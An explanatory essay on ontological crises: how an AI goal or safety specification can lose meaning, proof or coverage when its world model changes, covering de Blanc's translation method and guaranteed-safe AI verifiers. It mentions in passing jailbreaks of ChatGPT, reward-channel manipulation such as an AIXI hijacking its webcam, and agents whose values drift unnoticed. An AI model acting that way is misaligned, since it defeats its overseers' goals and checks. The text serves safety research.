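# World-model revision in guaranteed-safe AI and the ontological crisis problem

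## Guaranteed-safe AI and the worry about changing concepts

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things that its current model of the world no longer contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent first uses classical physics, where the movement of atoms determines temperature, so its goal is a condition on atoms. Then it adopts quantum physics. De Blanc argues that atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental in quantum physics, and the agent's new model may not refer to them at all. The goal is still stored as the programmers wrote it, but the agent has no way to work out how well a state of the new model meets it.

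When physicists went through the same change, they redefined temperature in quantum terms, and the new definition agrees with the classical one wherever the classical one worked. But they already knew what they wanted temperature for, while the agent has only the formula about atoms.

De Blanc wrote about agents that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. Guaranteed-safe AI, a newer line of research, works with proofs of safety instead, but its safety requirements are also stated in terms of a model that may later have to change.

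### Guaranteed-safe AI in plain words

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to provide quantitative mathematical guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family. Several of its seventeen authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had already published separate research agendas of this kind.

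Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the limits of testing. Testing shows a developer how a system behaves only in the cases tried, while an opponent can look for other cases and some will arise by chance. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They would prefer to rely on theory, as civil engineers do. By the figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures.

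The proposal has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves, or at least bounds, how well the system meets the specification, and it produces a checkable result called a *certificate*. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and for each order the system must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a fixed bound.

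Guaranteed-safe AI uses a world model because, without one, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and outputs. It could show that the screening system never approves a sequence on a banned list, but not that nobody falls ill. Illness happens outside the machine, so a proof about it needs some account of how an approved sequence leads to a sick person. The specification therefore takes its terms from the world model, and in the proof "pathogen", "person" and "collision" mean exactly what the model defines them to mean.

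Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, stresses in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the world model is best thought of as separate from the AI system. People state the specification in terms of this shared model, and the verifier uses the same model for its checks. Whether a language model has some internal picture of the world is a different question.

A guarantee "relative to the world model" is conditional. If the world behaves as the model describes, the system will stay within the specification, or will do so with at least a certain probability. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much model error can weaken such a guarantee. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and at each step the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong. The probability that the system meets the specification in the real world is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error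 chance of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. They therefore want the model to represent its own uncertainty, for example as a set of candidate models, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is uncertain.

In that calculation, a wrong model is one that predicts badly. But the quantum model of de Blanc's agent may predict better than the classical one at every step and still leave the goal without a value, and no choice of ε accounts for that.

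Revisions are also likely to be routine. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a world model detailed enough to express the specification, and they note that a more abstract model can make verification more tractable, though it loses some accuracy. Engineers who start with a coarse model will want to add to it as they learn more, even without a major change in physics.

### Friendly AI and the word "ontology"

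De Blanc worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the home of Friendly AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, used the name "Friendly AI" for the project of building an AI that can improve itself and whose goals remain good for people while it does. On this view, the builders might get one chance to set the goal. A system that learns and rewrites its own program will end up quite unlike the one they inspected, and by then it may be too capable for anyone to correct. So the goal has to stay intact through every change, including changes in what the system takes the world to be made of.

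In this literature, an "ontology" is the set of states, objects and properties that a model uses to describe the world. This is narrower than the philosophical sense, the study of what exists. A floor plan that shows only rooms and doors has an ontology of rooms and doors, so someone who wants to give orders about the heating pipes needs a different plan.

The standard mathematical picture of an agent ties its goal to its ontology. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes that picture as a world model plus a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. This all requires a fixed list of possible courses of events. If the list changes, Bayes's rule doesn't determine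 how to rewrite the utility function.

Could the builders simply forbid the change? De Blanc's reply is that an agent with a fixed ontology is not a very powerful agent. There is also a practical bind. Programmers can write a goal by hand only over a model they understand, and they may well not understand a model that the agent has learned from experience. Hence the order of events in de Blanc: people specify the goal over a model they can read, and the agent moves on to a better one later. (He proposes a method for translating the goal, and tries it on a toy example.)

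The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, also applies the term "ontological crisis" to humans. Someone who stops believing in God may find that goals based on that belief are now obsolete or even senseless, and has to rebuild their preferences. The entry describes three possible outcomes for an artificial agent. The agent might keep pursuing its old goals, which could in the worst case threaten humanity's existence. It might become unable to make sense of the world, in which case it would pose no threat. Or it might re-evaluate its preferences and end up with very unfriendly ones, perhaps without anybody noticing until something went wrong.

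One way around all this is to define the goal over the agent's own sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about atoms. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may try to manipulate. Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI reject specifications about inputs and outputs for much the same reason. Both lines of research need goals or specifications about the world outside the machine, and these have to be written in a model's vocabulary.

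### Does the older problem return?

The question, then, is whether a change of world model does to a safety specification what quantum physics did to the temperature goal.

Some features of guaranteed-safe AI suggest a milder version of the ontological crisis problem. De Blanc's agent holds both the model and the goal, and it has to resolve the crisis before it can plan. With a separate world model, people can compare the revision with the specification before anything runs. If the specification no longer makes sense, the verifier cannot issue a certificate, and a new system stays switched off. The specification may also need fewer concepts. Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, wants to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, and to leave the full account of human values for later. Fewer terms then have to keep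 their meaning after a revision, though he concedes that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify.

Two other features make the problem worse. A system already operating under an old certificate keeps running unless someone withdraws the certificate. Also, an agent with a slightly mistranslated temperature goal will probably keep the room a little too warm, but a proof about a slightly different condition doesn't establish the original one, and nobody can tell from the proof alone whether the difference matters.

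Dalrymple came close to drawing the link himself in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he posted in December 2022 under the name davidad. He sketched a system in which people keep two sets of formal documents under version control, one for causal models of the world and one for preferences. He noted in a parenthesis that the preference models "will need to be 'rebased' when the causal model they are relative to changes". Programmers use "rebase" for replaying their own edits on top of a newer version of the shared code. This can happen automatically, but if the edits refer to lines that are gone, a person has to resolve the conflict. The parenthesis does not explain how preferences would be rebased, and the post does not mention ontological crises by name. Dalrymple has since called the draft largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, his programme for the UK's Advanced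 Research and Invention Agency. In another remark from the same month, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he referred to checking a safety property against "alien and shifting predictive ontologies".

His 2023 list comes close to an answer. He proposes that people check "the ontology, and the specification", and that AI systems help them connect high-level terms to low-level physics, since physical phenomena are likely to be robust even when powerful AI changes the world dramatically. The temperature example fits this proposal poorly, because its goal was already defined in terms of physics, and it was the physics that changed. Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by arguing that today's best theories appear to be completely accurate within certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. That deals with surprises where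 known physics fails, but it helps less with words like "harm" or "person", where the uncertain part is the link between the physics and the word.

In the discussion under *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, one commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that allows for at least everything real people might do. The question is about getting an adequate model in the first place, but it also bears on revision, because if the first model is bound to be poor, people will have to replace it, perhaps more than once.

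### Meaning, proof and coverage

A revision of the world model can cost a safety specification three different things.

| What is lost | What the revision does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Leaves a term of the specification undefined | A will leaves money to "my only nephew", and there turn out to be two |
| Proof | Leaves the specification defined but no longer proved | A lift takes eight people on the assumption that each weighs 75 kg, and the passengers turn out to be heavier |
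| Coverage | Leaves the specification proved but silent about a harm now visible | A house passes its inspection for wiring and damp, and the owner then learns about radon, a radioactive gas, in the cellar |

All three problems can arise in DNA screening. Suppose the first world model labels every sequence, taken alone, as harmful or harmless. Biologists then revise the model because a customer can order several harmless pieces and join them into a dangerous whole. In the new model, harm is a property of combinations, so "this sequence is harmful" loses its meaning because it has no settled truth value for a single order.

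Now suppose that harm is still a property of single sequences, and the revision adds a newly discovered route by which living cells turn a seemingly safe sequence into a toxin. The rule against toxins is unchanged and still clear. But the old proof did not cover that route, so it doesn't show that the system is safe under the new model. The system may still be safe, and running the verifier again might prove it.

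A specification can lose coverage when the world model is revised. For example, the specification may cover only harm to people, while the revised model also includes agriculture and predicts that a sequence harmless to people would destroy wheat. The old proof may still hold under the new model, and the system will keep approving orders for that sequence.

Some of these losses are easier to notice than others. Software that checks formal specifications will normally reject an undefined term, much as a compiler rejects a program that calls a deleted function, so developers usually notice a loss of meaning unless someone has hastily matched the old term to the wrong new one. They discover a loss of proof only by running the verifier again on the new model. Rerunning the verifier does not reveal a loss of coverage, because the system still satisfies the existing specification. Somebody has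 to read the new model and ask whether it contains anything that the specification ought to forbid.

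## The original problem: carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc wanted a computer to translate the programmers' goal into any other model the agent might adopt. He expected a practical agent to divide its belief among many models, so the computer would do all the translating before anyone switched the agent on. For the paper, he simplified the problem to two models. The programmers defined the goal over an old model, O₀, and the agent now believes that a new one, O₁, is more accurate.

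### How the translation works

Both are finite-state models whose states are hidden, meaning the agent cannot observe them directly. At each time step the agent acts, and the model moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. That next state then produces an observation, with probabilities that depend only on it.

Matrices hold all of these probabilities. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, in which each column gives the probability of every next state from one current state. A single output matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. A model with n states, m actions and s observations therefore consists of m matrices of size n × n and one of size s × n. De Blanc treats the actions and observations as fixed facts about the agent's body, so they are the same in both models.

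The goal is a utility function U over the old states. To extend it to the new states, de Blanc looks for a function φ that takes a new state and returns the old state it corresponds to. The translated goal is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then apply U". Often no single old state fits, so φ returns a probability for each old state, and the utility of a new state j is a weighted average:

(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ U(i) · φᵢⱼ

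Here φᵢⱼ is the weight that φ gives to old state i when the agent is in new state j.

Many functions would fit this description, so de Blanc sets some conditions. φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic (the same model with the states renamed), φ should be that renaming. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly a renaming. De Blanc defends this last condition by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. This assumption is fair when the new model only adds some detail, but it is much less safe for his own opening example, because a classical and a quantum model can agree on every thermometer reading and still share very little structure.

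To measure how close φ comes to a renaming, de Blanc borrows bisimulation from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if each can simulate the other. This needs a second function, from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. φ translates a new state into the old model, the old model predicts the result of action x, and φ⁻¹ translates that prediction back. The outcome, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to the new model's prediction, T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same observations.

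"Close" here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly an approximate probability distribution stands in for a true one. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows without limit as the approximation gives less and less probability to something that really happens. De Blanc treats each column of a matrix as a distribution and adds up the divergences of the columns. The models' own matrices count as the true ones and the translated matrices as the approximations. A program then searches for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make this total as small as possible:

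Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the last two terms. The sizes of those matrices don't match, and de Blanc's text describes the version given here.)

### The corridor

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 in the fourth cell and 0 in the others.

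Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end. He allows that one could, with some stretching, argue for stopping a step short because the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer seems wrong to him.

His program used hill-climbing. It started from random values for φ and φ⁻¹ and kept making small changes that improved the total. A search like this can get stuck at a solution that beats its neighbours without being the best overall, and the program found several of those. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

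| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells match the old end cells, and the new middle cell corresponds almost evenly to the old second and third cells. U is 1 only in the old fourth cell, so the translated utility is the bottom row of the table, which preserves the goal by assigning 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other cell.

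De Blanc also points out that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, though this overstates the result for the middle cell. By his own figures, the new middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of 0.276, which is lower than the probability of its coming back as its left neighbour (0.360) or its right neighbour (0.355). Translation also makes predictions less accurate. Moving right from the middle cell takes the agent to the fourth cell, but when the move is predicted through the old model, the published matrices multiply out to a probability of about 0.36 for the fourth cell and about 0.50 for the fifth. These errors don't harm the goal, because the sensor can recognise the right end and φ matches it exactly.

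### A ban instead of a goal

Safety specifications mostly forbid things, so suppose that the programmers had banned the agent from the old third cell. De Blanc does not discuss a ban, so the numbers here are a new calculation from his published matrix. The ban gives the old third cell a violation score of 1 and every other old cell a score of 0. φ translates these scores into the third row of the table, where entering the new fourth cell is a full violation and entering the new middle cell is 0.496 of one.

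The middle cell counts as 0.496 of a violation because the four-cell model has no single cell that corresponds to it. An agent that still counted four cells would take it for the third cell after walking in from the left end, and for the second cell after walking in from the right. The fraction does not reflect uncertainty about the agent's position. The agent may know that it is in the middle cell, and more observations would not change the number.

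An agent that maximises utility can multiply a fraction like this by the penalty and weigh the result against its other goals. But a strict ban needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of one half, the agent is allowed to enter the middle cell, by a margin of 0.004. But the corridor is symmetrical, so reflecting the whole solution from left to right gives another φ with exactly the same score. In that φ, the middle cell is 0.503 of the old third cell, so the same cut-off keeps the agent out.

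A cautious engineer would ban every new cell that has any share in the old one. This resembles sound abstraction, in which a coarse model must include every behavior possible in the finer one. Here it adds only one cell to the ban. But numerical searches tend to leave small stray values. The published φ⁻¹, for example, links the old third cell to the new first cell with a weight of 0.001. In a large model, a ban on every non-zero share might cover most of the states.

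The programmers' reason for the ban would settle the matter much better than any cut-off. If they banned the third cell because the floor is weak there, a person could inspect the floor to find where it is weak. φ can't use that information, because φ depends only on how the agent moves and what its sensor shows.

### What the method leaves open

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to finite-state models and becomes computationally intractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors, when two models use time steps of different lengths, or when a model is continuous. He also suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

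In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought that changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when its two arguments are swapped. De Blanc says which matrix counts as the true one, but not why he prefers this measure to others. A later blog post, *What's a good ontology?* (2015), treats the paper as a preliminary attempt at the wider question of when changing the number of variables in a model leaves its answer unchanged.

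The goal of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, needs no translation between models because it concerns only percepts, the agent's sensor readings. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) sharpens de Blanc's objection to reward signals by arguing that a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind would behave as intended only until it could take decisive control of its reward channel. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, the online encyclopaedia Yudkowsky helped to found, gives the example of an AIXI whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds. It could build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it such pictures, without producing any diamonds.

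The set of possible percepts stays the same only while the agent keeps the same sensors, so if the agent got a new camera, someone would have to translate a percept-based goal too. De Blanc's method itself relies on percepts, since two terms of his formula compare predicted observations.

### Diamonds and the search for carbon

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) turns the problem into a harder puzzle with a simpler goal. It asks for a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond, given practically unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky chose diamond because its definition looks crisp. It consists of carbon atoms each bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. Nobody has to work out what people value, so if the puzzle is still hard, the complexity of human values can't be the whole reason that alignment is hard. In an easier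 version, the agent need not reason about itself or about other agents like it. Yudkowsky thinks the main difficulty left in that version is plausibly ontology identification, which means finding what a goal refers to inside whatever model the agent uses.

Arbital's article describes two ways that task can go wrong. The programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so can't define a carbon atom in fundamental terms. Or they may know the physics but be unable to identify the diamonds in a model that the agent has learned. According to the article, the second problem will probably come first, since an AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. De Blanc's method offers little help with learned models because it needs the full matrices of both models, and a model that exists only as a learned program doesn't come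 with a list of its states.

An agent with common sense that learned nuclear physics would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. The article calls this step "utility rebinding" and states that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. Strictly speaking, φ is a candidate, but it has only been applied to a corridor.

Rebinding can also force a decision that the old goal did not require. Someone who knows only about atoms has no opinion on carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing "any number of neutrons". The article compares this with whether a chimpanzee is a person. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, whether or not anyone intended that. A safety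 specification that protects persons would have the same problem, and φ could not resolve it because φ depends only on structure.

Asking its programmers when it is unsure may not help an AI that defines "programmer" in its old ontology, because it may be unable to find any programmers in its new one. Guaranteed-safe AI is better off here, provided that people control the specification and the world model and can correct the system without it having to recognise them first.

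Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), considered a system that learns its goal from labelled examples. Programmers who know only atomic physics give it possible outcomes, each labelled with how much diamond it contains, and hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in the system's world model. Then the system develops a nuclear model, and the tool finds no atoms in it. Every outcome under the new model looks equally worthless to the system. Its behaviour would then depend on the tiny probability it still assigns to fundamental carbon atoms existing somewhere.

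Soares suggests that the system might work out what the labels referred to using its methods for explaining sensor data, and then reattach the labels whenever it finds a better explanation. He considers this promising but thinks formalising it will require new ideas. In particular, he wants a better understanding of models with several levels, since people rarely think about everyday things as collections of atoms.

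Critics have questioned whether this is the right problem to work on. A commenter on the Arbital article calls it an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond seems so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into a model by hand, which the commenter believes everyone agrees is a dead end for real goals. If a system instead learned from experience what a programmer is, it could use the same learning to recognise a programmer under new physics. According to a comment under *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, any solution to the problem of inferring people's goals from their behaviour would probably also deal with ontology identification, but the reverse does not seem to hold.

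These are good objections to a research programme about agents that learn their goals. They are weaker against the worry about guaranteed-safe AI, because guaranteed-safe AI relies on people writing a specification in the terms of an explicit model, which is much the same as what the first commenter calls a dead end. Learned translation between models may still help, but someone would have to show that the translation is right.

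It may also be a mistake to look for one general solution. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the name covers many problems, which vary in difficulty and need different methods. One broad group concerns a model's level of detail, or granularity, and the corridor seems to belong to it. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers for usually choosing examples where it is fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve the crisis.

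Relativity provides a less obvious example. Suppose an agent wants people to enjoy as many happy years as possible. Under Newtonian physics all clocks agree, but under relativity a traveller close to the speed of light ages more slowly than the people at home. If the agent counts years at home, it can gain by launching happy people into space at high speed. If it counts the years that people live through before some date on Earth, it has a reason to stop them from moving at all. The original goal doesn't favour either way of counting.

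### Rescuing a goal

All of these methods presuppose that a goal is worth keeping when the things it refers to turn out to be made of something else. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends that assumption. It recommends that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, Y should take X's place in the utility function. For example, if people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles, they should go on valuing warmth as a kind of motion rather than conclude that it does not exist and give up on it.

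The article presents this as a norm, without claiming that logic requires it. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that values moving particles. The argument is aimed at people who haven't made up their minds and would probably rather not end up valuing nothing.

The rule is harder to apply when the old concept combined different things. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fire, they would have to decide whether both still count. Sometimes the old theory was false, as when scientists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. For someone who had come to value caloric, the article suggests going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and starting again from there, rather than looking for the nearest thing to caloric in modern physics, perhaps electricity.

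For the banned cell, this would mean going back to the reason for the ban, which was the weak floor. This works only if people have kept a record of why they wrote the specification, because the formula does not contain the reason.

In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai (2012) was less confident that a rescue is always possible. He described a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model consists of everyday objects, and its utility function takes those objects as inputs. When a prankster "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics, the utility function receives inputs of the wrong kind and the robot crashes.

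Humans can learn particle physics without breaking down, and Wei Dai thinks this is because they never really switch to a model of the world based on particles. They keep their old model of people and things, leave their values as they are, and use physics only where it improves a prediction, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain. He calls this clever, but doubts that it can cope with a future in which people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. He also disputes the usual example of an ontological crisis, losing faith in God. The new model is the old one with the number of gods set to zero, so the change is mild compared with a move to particles.

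Our everyday models evolved piecemeal, and Wei Dai worries that there may be no principled way to translate values out of them. A commenter on the post replied that the problem instead has too many solutions. If we only require the robot to keep collecting change in its original surroundings, a huge number of translated goals will pass. The corridor is a small example of this, because its two mirror-image maps score equally well but disagree about the middle cell.

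Another reply is that one process already leads from the world to a person's everyday picture of it, and a second leads from that picture to a value judgement. Run in sequence, the two assign values directly to the world. This has the form U∘φ, with human perception and thought in place of φ. It would be an answer if anyone could write that process down, and if it gave sensible results for things no human has yet had to judge, such as group minds.

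### Would an agent ever abandon its ontology?

One objection is that a Bayesian agent cannot switch from one ontology to another if its programmers write its prior and its goal in the same terms. The prior assigns a probability to each hypothesis the agent can consider, so all of those hypotheses use the programmers' terms, and Bayes's rule never gives any probability to a hypothesis outside the prior. The agent will either become more and more confused or find some way to explain its observations in the original terms, and its utility function will still apply in both cases.

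Suppose the agent in the corridor can consider only four-cell corridors and is certain that its moves always succeed. It starts at the left end, moves right three times, and finds that it is not at the right end. It had given this observation a probability of zero, so Bayes's rule requires dividing by zero, and the agent has no beliefs left to act on. If it instead assumes that a move fails one time in a hundred, it will conclude that one of its moves failed, try again, and reach the right end. The goal then carries over without translation, as the objection predicts. The ban carries over less well, because the forbidden "third cell" is the middle cell when the agent comes from the left and the fourth cell when it comes from the right.

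Arbital describes a larger case, an agent called AIXI-atomic that wants as much diamond as possible but can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that quantum physics is true. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It is not obvious what it would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

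So the objection is right about how such an agent would reason, and it identifies a gap: de Blanc never explains how an agent comes to believe a model that its prior left out. But a fixed ontology doesn't keep the goal safe. AIXI-atomic always has a well-defined utility function, but that function no longer refers to anything its programmers cared about. The article notes that an agent which gives quantum universes no probability behaves exactly like one that believes in them and doesn't care what happens there. Soares's system adopts the new physics but ends up in nearly the same position, acting on the slim chance that fundamental carbon exists somewhere.

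As a compromise, the agent could predict with any model but judge outcomes only in the original model's terms. It would still need φ to determine which old state each new state counts as.

In guaranteed-safe AI, people can replace the world model from outside, so no prior can prevent the move to a better one, but people can also choose not to replace it. Suppose the developers of the DNA screening system keep a model that labels single sequences, and attribute the illnesses caused by combined orders to random error. Every term in the specification would keep its definition, and the verifier would continue to issue certificates while customers assembled toxins from harmless-looking sequences.

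## How a safety specification depends on its world model

A small example shows which parts of a specification come from the world model. A warehouse robot shares an aisle with people. The model divides the aisle into cells and time into steps, and assigns a probability of at most 0.001 per step to a person entering the robot's cell. The specification allows a probability of at most 0.01 of this happening over ten steps.

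The verifier only has to do a short calculation. In each step, whatever happened before, the chance that nobody enters the cell is at least 0.999. The chance that nobody enters in ten steps is at least 0.999¹⁰, so the chance that somebody does is at most

1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996

This is below 0.01, so the verifier issues a certificate, but an eleventh step or a per-step bound of 0.00101 would put it over the limit. The formula looks like the earlier (1 − ε)ⁿ, but ε was the chance that the model is wrong, while 0.001 is part of the model, and the certificate relies on that value being correct.

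### The definition, symbol by symbol

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a guaranteed-safe system, starting with three sets. S contains the states of the world. In the warehouse, a state records which cell the robot is in and which cells have people in them. A contains the actions, such as moving one cell or waiting. O contains the observations, such as readings from the robot's laser scanner.

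The AI system is modeled as a policy, π, which takes the observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. Π is the set of all policies. The observations are scanner readings, and a policy never receives the state itself.

The world model is a function:

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

The function m takes the current state and an action. O × S is the set of all pairs of an observation and a next state, and Δ(O × S) is the set of all probability distributions over those pairs. P means "power set", the set of all subsets, so m returns a set of distributions rather than a single one. The warehouse model returns every distribution in which a person enters the robot's cell with probability at most 0.001. Such a set is called a credal set when it is convex, meaning that it also contains every mixture of its members. Sets of distributions suit cases where nobody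 can justify one exact probability. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar approach to modelling people, in which the model lists the ways a person might behave and the verifier has to check all of them.

A power set also includes the empty set. In the conventions of the *Safeguarded AI* material from ARIA, the UK agency that funds Dalrymple's programme, allowing the empty set means a model can be partial, so it sometimes gives no prediction. A verifier that checks every distribution in a set will find nothing wrong if the set is empty, so engineers would have to treat an empty set as a failure.

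M is the set of all world models, and the safety specification is a function of a policy and a model:

ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]

In the warehouse example, ψ(π, m) is the highest probability, across everything the model allows, that a person enters the robot's cell within ten steps. A separate "permissible set" defines which values are acceptable, in this case those from 0 to 0.01.

The verifier, V, takes the same policy and model and computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It returns a set of numbers because the exact value may be out of reach. In the warehouse, it returns the range from 0 to 0.00996, which lies inside the permissible set. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a verifier that never stops and keeps improving its estimate. (Their printed condition has each range contained in the later ones, which would let the estimates get wider. The text around it describes the opposite.)

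### One set of states

The definition fixes S, A and O first, and M then contains the functions built on those sets, so every model in M has the same states. This reading of the definition, which the paper does not point out, separates two kinds of revision.

Suppose the warehouse adds a shift, the aisle gets busier, and the per-step bound rises to 0.002. The new model is another member of M. Because ψ is a formula about states, it has a value in any model that has those states. The verifier now returns a bound of 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or 0.0198, about twice the limit, so the specification no longer has a proof. Its meaning is unchanged, and would be however much the predictions changed.

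Now suppose the new model records positions in centimetres and has no cells. Its states form a different set, so the model is not in M, and ψ has no value for it. One possible repair is to group the centimetres back into cells, but the definition doesn't supply a rule for doing so. Whoever writes the rule has to choose, for example, whether a person standing in one cell with an arm across the line counts as being in both.

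De Blanc's corridor was a case of this second kind, since his agent kept its actions and observations while its states changed. Likewise, the definition of a policy does not include S, so a warehouse robot with the same scanner and wheels can keep driving after its specification no longer has a value.

Choosing a huge S at the start, with every detail that anyone might later need, would make engineers face the same problem earlier. Every revision would then change only the dynamics, meaning how the same states follow one another, but ψ would need a sensible value for all of those models. The engineers would therefore have to decide in advance whether an arm across the line counts. They would know less at that point, and could decide only for the states they had thought of.

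The informal definition in the paper's main text is looser. It allows a guarantee to use several world models and several specifications, and it does not require the models to share their states. A team unsure whether to trust the cell model or the centimetre model could use both, but it would need a version of the specification for each, and someone would have to check that the two versions set the same safety requirement.

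In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals issued a month before the paper, ARIA had already asked for more than the formal definition contains. It wanted a language in which people could state and verify relations between models, including exact simulation, sound abstraction and approximation within a bounded distance. It also wanted version control under which a small change to one component would require only a small change to the certificate.

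*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current thesis, goes further in this direction. Ammann, who wrote it as programme director in May 2026, wants a "meta-ontology", a common base in which people can express, combine and refine many modelling languages, including ones with infinite or continuous state spaces. She also wants tools that let people update models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more. With such tools, people could keep both the cell model and the centimetre model, along with a checked statement of how they relate.

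This would fill a gap in the 2024 definition. Ammann describes specifications as claims in probabilistic temporal logic, which deals with how likely a condition is to hold at various times, and as questions about what would have happened otherwise. Both need predicates, and predicates need states that they can be true or false of. Even if a language can express many relations between two models, people still have to make the hardest choice, which is deciding which relation preserves what they meant by "in the robot's cell".

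### How much detail the model needs

A model needs enough detail to express the specification. In the aisle example, it must include where people are, not just how many there are, but it can leave out their names. The level of detail can also vary within one model. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie's account of Dalrymple's earlier plan, which Dalrymple proofread, gives the example of a robot in a room with a chemistry experiment. The model needs the laws of chemistry there to rule out an explosion, but without the experiment it can generally ignore the microscopic scale.

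Beyond that minimum, engineers trade accuracy against ease of verification. If the model divides a 20-metre aisle into one-metre cells, a robot and one person can occupy it in 400 ways. If the model records both positions to the centimetre, there are 4 million. The coarse model can also make the specification easier to write, since checking whether two things are "in the same cell" only requires comparing two numbers, while a specification in centimetres has to include the widths of the robot and the person. But the coarse model treats a person brushing against the robot across a cell boundary the same as one standing well over a metre away in that neighbouring cell.

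Dalrymple and colleagues also ask that the model include all potential future effects that are "relevant to the safety specification". The model therefore depends on the specification too, since the specification partly determines what the model has to contain. Suppose the robot can nudge a shelf so that a box falls on somebody two cells away. The specification covers only people entering the robot's cell, so a model without shelves meets the requirement. When a later model adds shelves and predicts the falling box, it reveals a gap in the specification, even though nobody had violated the definition.

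### Where "person" gets its meaning

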